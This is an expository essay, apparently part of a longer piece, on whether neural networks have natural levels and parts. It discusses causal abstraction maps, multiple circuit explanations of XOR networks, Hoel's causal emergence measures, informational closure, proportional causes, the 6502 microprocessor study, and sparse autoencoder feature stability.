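A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. They began with a network with three hidden layers that performed the task of comparing two pairs almost perfectly. With a linear map, which is essentially a rotation, the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. A researcher might conclude that the network no longer stores the two comparisons separately by that layer. With a non-linear map, itself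 a ten-layer network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for only one algorithm, which starts by copying the first object. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them. They think the map in the proof was too complicated to learn from the full set.

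Their experiment with language models used Pythia, a family of models built for research. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then continues "Kristi gave it to". The model should choose "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned this task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The 410-million model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The map was trained to make swaps produce the algorithm's answers, and it could do so because even random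 weights preserve a lot of information about the sentence.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how much the map itself had learned, by training it on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another. They could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, even with complex maps. With the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and a linear map did reasonably well. So the trained and untrained models did differ, and the original test hadn't detected this because it used the same names to train and test the map.

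### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without elaborate maps, a network can have several explanations that pass the usual tests. One example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first hidden unit adds the inputs, the second is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the first unit is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the output is 0, 1, 1 and 0.

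We could say that the first unit detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the output combines them into "at least one but not both". We could also say that the first unit already computes XOR, with 1 meaning yes and either 0 or 2 meaning no, and that the output passes on the result. Both explanations fit all four inputs. We can test them by giving the network (0,0) but setting the first unit to 2, its value for (1,1). The second explanation predicts no, while the first predicts yes because the first unit now signals "at least one" and the second unit doesn't signal "both". The output rises to 2, which counts as yes if the cutoff is a half, so the second explanation is wrong.

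Interventions don't always rule out all but one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. It was small enough to list every circuit, meaning any set of units and connections that links inputs to the output. They tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. There were on average about 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

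They also worked in the other direction, starting with algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two by hand. Both passed every interchange intervention, and together the two formulas matched the network in 159 different ways.

The first figure exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one is just the other plus a connection that doesn't change any answer. Several circuits may also be able to compute XOR because the network has spare parts. Each of them can be sufficient, much as Jones and Brown can both have a method that beats chance. They conflict only if each is supposed to be how the whole network gets its answer. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they held up under interventions on the full network and included two different algorithms.

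The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one explanation when they started with circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

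These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and a task with only four inputs offers few ways to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to logic gates, though the layers were still only three units wide. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit.

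### Does a simpler map find anything?

An obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The way the network computes gives a reason for this restriction, although it can also look like a rule that researchers adopt to get interesting results. If a feature lies along a direction in activation space, a unit in the next layer can compute its value with a single weighted sum. A ten-layer map can extract information that the network has no easy way to use.

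Sutter and colleagues have evidence that linear maps can identify the right algorithm. They used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match, then whether the second and third both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other two does, and answers yes if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart by looking only at the network's answers.

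They trained some networks to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in their second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained on matched that layer perfectly, while the other algorithm reached only about 75% in networks trained on the first algorithm and 65% in those trained on the second. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly.

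So a restricted map can reveal something that its user didn't put there. If linear maps merely stipulated an algorithm, the rival algorithm should have fitted just as well. But the training had placed each intermediate result in its own group of units, where a simple map could easily pick it out. The experiment shows that linear maps can recover an algorithm stored in a simple form, but not that networks usually store algorithms that way without being trained to.

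Some networks store variables non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern of activation, and its position in the sequence in the size of the pattern. A linear map can't separate these properly, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps might wrongly conclude that a variable was absent. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had shown that a causal variable was stored non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable place to start with such models, but this doesn't show that a network must store variables linearly to run an algorithm.

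Researchers also have no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow. They had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to read a feature from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the feature itself instead of revealing what the network uses. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled. In their language-model experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This inclined them towards linearity, but they said they couldn't formally justify the intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

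Another approach is to make the definition stricter. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, propose a form of abstraction that matches individual mechanisms as well as the effects of interventions. Each step of the algorithm must correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level components. This requirement is closer to what people seem to want when they deny that the machine with the unused comparison runs the three-gate algorithm. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet this standard.

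Researchers can also compare two networks without naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then test whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If the activations are about equally similar to both, the networks get a score close to 1 and probably work in the same way. If each network always resembles its own variants more, the score is 0.

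They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that rely on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. These scores matched what the investigators already knew about the networks' algorithms, even though all the networks gave nearly the same outputs.

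This is good evidence that networks can differ in algorithm as well as in behaviour. But Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so they still need to explain why linear relations should be the ones that matter. We also can't tell from their score which algorithm two networks share.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues keep the definition and accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match with it, because each map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They say some of these claims explain little, though. They think it would be hard to ask for more than a successful map if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of answers from one network at one time. But usually we also want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

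Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she has learned the three-gate algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of arrows pointing up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she can't, whatever she was using to compare faces didn't represent sameness in general. A lookup table that covers only shapes and faces makes no prediction about arrows.

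Huang and others (2025) applied this idea to language models. They used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables, and found that this helped predict how the models would behave on new versions of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, a new version might give the price in Turkish lira. The models tended to be right when they processed the new input with the algorithm they already used. The test with new names works similarly, since the map for the untrained model failed when the names changed.

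Geiger and colleagues sound like pragmatists when they say that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. A researcher does choose the standard a map must meet, such as predicting new cases, just as the observer of Simon's building chose how much error to accept, but the network determines which maps meet that standard. If she fixes the kind of map before she looks at the results, and its predictions hold for inputs she didn't use to train it, she has evidence that she found structure in the network. Adding layers to the map until her favourite algorithm fits would show only that the map is flexible.

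Testing a network on new inputs can't always show which of two explanations is right. The XOR network has only four inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, and both algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested give the right answer for all of them. To choose between such explanations, researchers would have to find something else that the two predict differently, such as which errors should appear when part of the network is damaged or how quickly it should learn a related task. If all those predictions are the same too, a realist has little reason to insist that only one explanation is true.

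## Can the best level of description be measured?

If a formula could pick out the best level, researchers wouldn't have to defend their own choice. Several scientists have proposed methods for doing this. The methods start from a complete account of how a system changes from one moment to the next, group the system's detailed states into fewer, broader ones, and test or score the result.

### Effective information

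The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. It holds that a grouped description of a system can have stronger causal relations than the detailed description beneath it. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) measures this strength by effective information (EI).

To calculate it, an investigator sets the system to each of its n states equally often and looks at which state comes next. Effective information is the amount, in bits, that the state she set tells her on average about the next one. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If p(j|i) is the probability that state i leads to state j, and p(j) is the overall probability of j across all her interventions, then

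EI = (1/n) × the sum, over all i and j, of p(j|i) × log₂[p(j|i) / p(j)].

Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C, it goes to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it stays in D. If the system is set to each state equally often, each state comes next a quarter of the time. Setting it to A, B or C raises the probability of each of those three states from 1/4 to 1/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits. The average over the four settings is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits.

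We can group A, B and C into a single state, M. M and D then each always lead back to themselves. If the investigator sets each state half the time, each intervention raises the probability of its outcome from 1/2 to 1, so the score is 1 bit. The grouped description has less detail but a higher score, and Hoel calls this gain causal emergence.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. Someone who uses all four states can try to send two bits per step, but the receiver will often confuse A, B and C. Someone who distinguishes only M from D sends one bit per step without errors. A 12-bit message takes six steps the first way and will probably arrive garbled, while the second way takes twelve steps and the message always arrives intact.

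The gain doesn't require randomness. Hoel also describes a network of six gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Grouping raises its score from 2.43 bits to 3 bits, because many of its detailed states lead to the same next state.

### Where the gain comes from

In the four-state example, Hoel's comparison changes the distribution of interventions as well as the description. A, B and C together receive three quarters of the interventions in the detailed description, but M, which groups them, receives half in the grouped description.

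Suppose the investigator keeps all four states but sets the system to A, B and C a sixth of the time each and to D half the time. Setting it to A now raises the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/6 to 1/3, and setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/2 to 1. Every intervention scores 1 bit, so the detailed description does too. If she uses the grouped description and gives M three quarters of the interventions, to match the original weighting, that description scores only 0.81 bits.

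| Weights on A, B, C and D | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's gain comes from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. There is no gain within either row, and no other example would produce one under a fixed weighting, because by a theorem of information theory, ignoring distinctions can't increase the information that one variable carries about another.

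Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the states. If D turned out to consist of three states that move among themselves at random, there would be six states, and the detailed and grouped descriptions would both score 1 bit, so grouping would gain nothing. If there were instead 999 states like A and one like D, the detailed score would fall to about 0.01 bits while the grouped score stayed at 1.

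Hoel acknowledges that grouping "warps" the weighting and treats this as the source of its power, just as an engineer gets more information through a noisy line by choosing which signals to send. He also considers the objection that the experimenter imposes the weighting. He replies that nature may itself push a system into some states more often than others, and that this may sometimes amount to weighting the groups equally. That is possible, but the best level would then depend on the system's surroundings as well as on the system. An investigator would have to find out how often the surroundings produce each state rather than assume equal weights.

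### Does grouping add causal power?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that effective information supports only an epistemic form of emergence, a gain in what we can explain or predict. Setting the system to M means setting it to A, B or C, so an intervention on the group is always also an intervention on the details. If grouping added causal power, something should also change at the detailed level, but only the description has changed. Dewhurst recommends treating such groups as real patterns in Dennett's sense. A realist about levels can accept this, because fidelity doesn't require the higher level to have powers that the lower level lacks.

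A more damaging criticism is that the highest-scoring description can group states that behave differently. Suppose a system has three states, P, Q and R. P leads to P or Q with equal probability. Q leads to P 40% of the time, to Q 40% of the time, and to R 20% of the time. R always leads back to itself. With equal weights, the detailed description scores 0.73 bits. Grouping P with Q raises the score to 0.76, more than any other grouping. But the grouped description gives a 10% chance of moving to R in one step, when the actual chance is zero from P and 20% from Q.

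Doctors had a similar problem with total cholesterol. Its effect on heart disease depends on whether LDL or HDL goes up, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. Averaging the two effects gives a definite number, but that number may not apply to any patient.

Critics have also found systems for which the formula's answer depends on the order of the calculation. Grouping the states and then following the system for two time steps gives a different description from working out the two-step changes first and then grouping the states. So the level the formula selects can depend on how often someone measures the system.

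### Hoel's revised score

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) replaces effective information with a score based on determinism and specificity. Determinism is high if each state has few possible successors, and specificity is high if different states have different successors. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is their sum minus 1. This equals effective information divided by log₂ n, its maximum for n states.

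The maximum is 2 bits for the four-state description and 1 bit for the two-state description. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.41 and 0.81 in the top row of the table, and 0.5 and 1 in the bottom row. The grouped description now scores higher under either weighting. It also scores higher in the six-state case, with 1 against 0.39, where the original measure showed no gain. Hoel still recommends weighting the states equally at each level, because people work out what a light switch does without first counting its atoms, but he no longer needs this assumption to show a gain.

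The revision meets the objection about weighting, but it changes what a gain means. Within each row, the two descriptions still carry the same number of bits, and only the number we divide by has changed. The higher score shows that distinguishing between A, B and C doesn't help predict what happens next. That is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on the observer, but finding it seems more like applying Dennett's test for a shorter description than discovering extra causation. Hoel denies that emergence is just compression, on the grounds that grouping also removes uncertainty about causes and effects. In this example, though, the only uncertainty it removes is about which of A, B and C will come next, and the grouped description doesn't mention those states.

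Hoel's original theory selected a single best level, while the revised one allows several to contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) compares each grouping of a system's states with all the finer groupings it could be built from, and keeps it only if it scores higher than all of them. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, counting the one that leaves them all separate, but usually only a small share survive. One example system has a starting state, two states that form a cycle, and two where the system ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings of these five states, five survive, and the one that contributes most divides the system into start, cycle and end.

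Another of their examples has six states and scores 0.63 without any grouping. Sorting the states into three suitable pairs raises the score to 0.84, while a different sorting into three groups lowers it to 0.13. This is good evidence that some ways of dividing up a system are better than others. Someone who chose the second grouping for convenience could predict very little about which group the system would be in later from the group it is in now.

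### Levels that predict themselves

Software offers another way to think about a self-contained level. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the individual electrons in the transistors. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for levels in natural systems that are similarly independent of the details below them.

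They call a level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete lower-level past does. One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and, with some fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, there is a 75% chance of picking one of them, whichever 30 they are. So we need only the current number on the left to predict later numbers. There are 41 possible numbers but over a trillion ways to divide the individual molecules between the chambers. If some molecules moved more easily than others, the number alone would no longer be enough.

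For systems whose next state depends only on the present one, a simple test of a grouping is that all the states in a group must have the same chance of moving to any given group. A, B and C pass because they always stay within M, but P and Q fail because only Q can lead to R. The investigator needs no weights for this test, since she compares the states one by one, but she does need them to measure how badly a grouping fails. If P and Q are equally likely, knowing which of them the system is in gives about 0.11 bits of information about whether R comes next.

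Computational closure is a related idea. For each level, Rosas and colleagues construct the smallest model that predicts the level as well as its own past allows, by merging all histories that lead to the same predictions. A level is computationally closed if merging states of the lower level's model produces its own model. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a grouping of a system's present states is informationally closed, it is also computationally closed. The reverse doesn't hold, so a level can be computationally closed even though some lower-level detail still helps to predict it.

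Several levels of one system can be closed at the same time, so closure does not single out one level as correct. Rosas and colleagues imagine a walker on a network of communities, with strong links within each community and weak links between them. Suppose two communities have 10 places each and three have 20. Knowing the walker's current community is enough to predict the next one, even without the walker's exact location. Knowing only the size of the current community is also enough to predict the size of the next one.

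A closed level need not consist of neighbouring or similar parts either. In another example, cells in a ring are on or off, and a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Each cell is counted three times, once for itself and once for each neighbour, so if the total number of cells that are on is odd now, it will be odd at every later step, and likewise if it is even. Whether the total is odd or even is therefore a closed level, though it depends on every cell in the ring.

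Although closure is a strict test of prediction, it doesn't help much in deciding which level matters. Both ways of pairing the cells in Simon's building pass the test, including the one whose averages are poor estimates of the cells' temperatures. Pure noise also passes, since no lower-level detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by comparing the models of the levels. The smallest model of noise has only one state, so it doesn't compute anything. The comparison rules out levels like this but leaves many others.

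### Causes that fit their effects

Philosophers have a related idea about how much detail a cause should have. Stephen Yablo's standard example, from 1992, is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. "It was scarlet" is true but too specific as an explanation, because she would also have pecked at something crimson. "It was coloured" is too general, because she wouldn't have pecked at something blue. "It was red" is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what made a difference to whether she pecked and leaves out the rest.

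James Woodward connects proportionality to interventions. A good description of a cause should specify which changes to the cause would change the effect, and leave out distinctions that make no difference. We could look for such a description by starting with the most detailed account of the cause and merging any two states that have the same effect. Closure is similar, but it requires the states at a level to predict that level's own future, while proportionality allows the effect to be something else.

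The result depends on which effect we want to explain. If the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson and the effect is the force of the peck, "red" is too general and we need the exact shade. The result also depends on the alternatives. If the only cards in the experiment are scarlet and blue, "scarlet" and "red" divide them in the same way, so no data from those cards could show which description is better.

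For example, some units in a neural network replace negative sums with zero. The proportional explanation of why such a unit's activation is 0 is that the sum wasn't positive. Whether it was −2 or −5 is irrelevant. Among positive sums, every difference changes the activation, but many of those differences may not matter if we only want to explain which of two names a language model chose.

### Measuring a trained network

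Applying these measures to trained networks is difficult because networks have so many possible states. Even ten units that can only be on or off have 1,024 possible states. The largest systems in Jansma and Hoel's tests had 40 states, and for those they had to use a search that doesn't check every grouping. They also assumed they knew the probability of moving from each state to every other. A researcher studying a trained network can calculate the effect of any particular set of activations, but there are too many sets to list.

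One way around this is to measure a single feature instead of searching for the best grouping. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does this with Ψ, a measure that Rosas and others had defined earlier. The feature is a representation that the model learns from the states of a pool of connected artificial neurons. Ψ is the information the feature carries about its own next value, minus the sum of the information each neuron carries about that value by itself. The study recalculates Ψ after each pass through the training data and compares it with its value after the first pass.

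Suppose the feature is whether two on-off units match, all four combinations are equally likely, and the feature never changes. The feature carries 1 bit about its own future, but either unit alone carries no information about that future, so Ψ is 1. If ten units instead each hold a copy of the feature, it predicts itself just as well, but Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 because the formula counts the same bit ten times. A positive Ψ is therefore sufficient but not necessary for emergence in this sense, as the 2026 study notes. A rise in Ψ during training may mean that the feature has become better at predicting itself, or only that the neurons duplicate less information.

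Hoel also objects that measures of emergence based on mutual information from a system's ordinary behaviour depend on how varied that behaviour is. For example, in a loop of gates that only copy a value, each gate fully determines the next, but the measured information is low if the loop nearly always starts with the same value. Interventions avoid this problem, but a researcher then has to decide which ones to make.

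That decision can change which level comes out best, as it does for the small network that compares two pairs of objects. Each pair has two units in the network's first hidden layer. Both are 0 if the objects match, and one is 1 if they don't. A researcher wants the simplest description of this layer that predicts the network's answer after any intervention she allows.

If she always replaces the whole layer's activations at once, she needs only two groups of states, those that lead to yes and those that lead to no. This grouping is perfectly proportional to the answer but explains almost nothing, because it leaves out the two comparisons. She could group the activations of any language model in the same way, by the word they lead to.

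If she also replaces the activations for one pair at a time, two groups are no longer enough. A state in which both pairs match and a state in which neither does both lead to yes. But if she sets the second pair's units to the values they have for a mismatched pair, the first state leads to no and the second still leads to yes. To predict this, she has to record separately whether each pair matches. That makes four groups, one for each combination of results from the two comparisons in the three-gate algorithm.

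If she also replaces single units, she has to know which unit of a mismatched pair is active, because setting that unit to 0 makes the pair look matched, while setting the other to 0 changes nothing. She must then distinguish three states for each pair, so the layer needs nine groups.

The numbers two, four and nine are facts about the network, and a researcher who got a different number would have made a mistake. But she can't use proportionality to decide whether to replace whole layers, pairs or single units. She could justify replacing pairs by pointing out that the network has separate units for each pair, but that justification relies on a claim about the network's parts.

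## Does a trained network have natural parts?

To explain how a network performs a task, a researcher needs to match parts of the network with steps in the task. Nobody chose those parts in advance, so either training produced them or the researcher has to impose them. She can test a method for finding parts on a machine whose parts are already known before she trusts it.

### A processor with known parts

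In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by sending numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. These are engineered levels of the kind Newell described.

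Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by studying animals or people in whom it is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated this by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. About 1,560 transistors stopped all three games when jammed, and about as many made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 do simple jobs that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, if only Donkey Kong happened to subtract while starting up, breaking the circuit for subtraction would stop only Donkey Kong.

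Another standard method is to plot a tuning curve, which shows how a cell's activity varies with some property of what the animal sees. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording showed had a direct role in setting it. Correlations between transistors didn't help either. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated them as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch on together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, which some neuroscientists take as a clue to how the neurons interact.

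The methods picked up real signals. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of the whole chip with six patterns, some followed its clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. But no method revealed the registers, the adders or the cycle of instructions. Every video game uses many of these parts, so a game is too broad a behaviour to isolate one of them. The methods also measured transistors singly, in pairs or in broad averages, while the chip's real parts are groups nested inside other groups. Jonas and Kording think that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they had controlled which instruction was running, and that anyone who knew about adders could have searched for them.

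The experiment is evidence about the methods, not about whether levels exist. The chip had clear parts and the methods missed them, so a failure to find parts in a neural network doesn't show that it has none. A unit that responds to brightness may also have as little to do with brightness as those five transistors did. Researchers can at least choose every input to a network, which makes it easier to isolate one task. But they can't assume it contains adders, because nobody designed it to have any.

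### Why single neurons are poor parts

The obvious candidates for a network's natural parts are its units, often called neurons. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that neurons disappointed the researchers who first tried them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. No single label fits such a neuron.

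According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first neuron's activation is 1 for cats and −1 for contracts, and the second's is 1 for chess and −1 for rain. A text about cats and chess gives the activations (1, 1), from which later layers can recover both topics. In a text about cats and contracts, the two values cancel out, so the activations are (0, 0) and both topics are lost. The layer can therefore store four features in two neurons, as long as the features that share a neuron rarely occur together. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, even though each neuron represents two features.

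A larger layer has room for many more features. A space with hundreds of dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and features stored along them interfere with each other only slightly. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the first network's activations. For each set of activations, its encoder gives every element of the dictionary a number, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder multiplies each element's direction by its number and adds up the results, plus a constant, to rebuild the activations. In a common design, training reduces

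(squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (penalty for the elements in use).

The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Suppose the activations are (1, 0.2), the dictionary contains the four directions from the example, and the loss is the squared error plus λ for each element in use. Using "cats" at strength 1 and "chess" at strength 0.2 rebuilds the activations exactly, so the loss is 2λ. Using "cats" alone leaves a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.04 + λ. If λ is greater than 0.04, the loss is lower without "chess".

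Other designs fix the number of elements used at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained such dictionaries on a layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A dictionary using 32 elements at a time accounted for 86% of the variation in the activations, and one using 80 accounted for 90%.

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong features, although it is meant to reveal the network's own. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that stores three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one element for each colour and each shape has six elements and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with one element for each combination has nine elements but uses only one. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, so if there is room for nine elements, the penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". *From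 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also explains that, without further assumptions, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate features that always occur together.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks into smaller ones). To test whether sparse autoencoders find such a set, they trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 elements on one layer of GPT-2.

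To test completeness, they added elements from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A fall in error meant that the element supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and a rise meant that it duplicated something already there. They could usually predict the result from the element's cosine similarity to those in the smaller dictionary, which is 1 for two elements that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every element in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

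Leask and colleagues tested whether elements were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 elements. The second autoencoder had 2,304 elements and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An element for Albert Einstein broke into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of an element's parts, a language model picked the element out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

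The first result is weak evidence against natural parts, because a dictionary can leave out a natural part, just as a pocket guide to birds can leave out owls. The second result is stronger evidence, because it suggests that an element with a clear meaning may still be a combination of others. But the smaller elements accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not fully explain the Einstein element. The "scientists" element might also split into smaller ones if someone trained a third dictionary.

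Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a known property, such as whether a review was favourable, varied between sets of texts.

### What comes back in every run

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, so two dictionaries of the same size can also differ by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, two dictionaries of about 131,000 elements shared only 30% of them. Smaller dictionaries for a much smaller model shared 42%. When they trained nine dictionaries for the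 smaller model, about 35% of the elements in any one still appeared in none of the others, including some elements with a clear meaning.

Leask and colleagues found that 94% of elements matched between dictionaries of the same size. Paulo and Belrose point out that such high figures came from smaller dictionaries and an older design, which penalises activity without fixing how many elements are in use. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of elements had a unique match, and suggests that this is expected with large dictionaries. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues found far more agreement between dictionaries that were larger relative to the number of activations. The share of matching elements therefore can't be treated as a simple fact about the network.

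To see which elements reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 elements on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. About 52% of the elements in a dictionary reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing the stable elements harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable elements tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation.

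The unstable elements were more than noise. Suppose the activations for some group of inputs spread evenly over a plane. One dictionary might describe the plane using north and east, and another using north-east and south-east. The two dictionaries have no direction in common, but they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they had squeezed into a plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the directions they found for the 20 in the plane usually changed between runs.

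In GPT-2, the unstable elements from one run also covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. This is weaker than the evidence from the artificial case, because the region took up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap substantially by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some elements may be unstable for other reasons.

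Their most useful test for a realist trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable elements collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the elements could still score well, much as a flexible alignment map can fit an algorithm to an untrained model. So a clear meaning is poor evidence that an element reflects something the network learned. Reappearance from run to run is better evidence but still not enough, since two elements can point in similar directions without having the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also compares how removing each element changes the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose between the sixth and eleventh layers.

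These comparisons are all between dictionaries for the same network. Features that appear in different networks would be stronger evidence of natural parts, because the networks themselves would have been trained separately, not just the dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Junxuan Wang and others, who identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. But models trained on similar text might share features because of structure in the text, so a match wouldn't show that each model uses the feature in the same way.

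### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the differences between dictionaries are compatible with a single underlying set of features. They consider a network whose activations are always exact sums of at most K features from a list of M. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe these activations exactly with fewer than K elements at a time, and that a dictionary with fewer than M elements in total would sometimes need at least 2K at once.

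The theorem does not cover the example of the coloured shapes, where nine elements allowed a description with one element at a time instead of two, because the example does not meet one of its conditions. Peng and colleagues assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary independently. In the example, nothing is both red and blue, and every colour and shape has the same strength. If blue could be faint or vivid while "square" stayed the same, one "blue square" element could no longer rebuild every case exactly. The theorem therefore gives a reason to believe in atomic features only to the extent that a network's features vary in this way.

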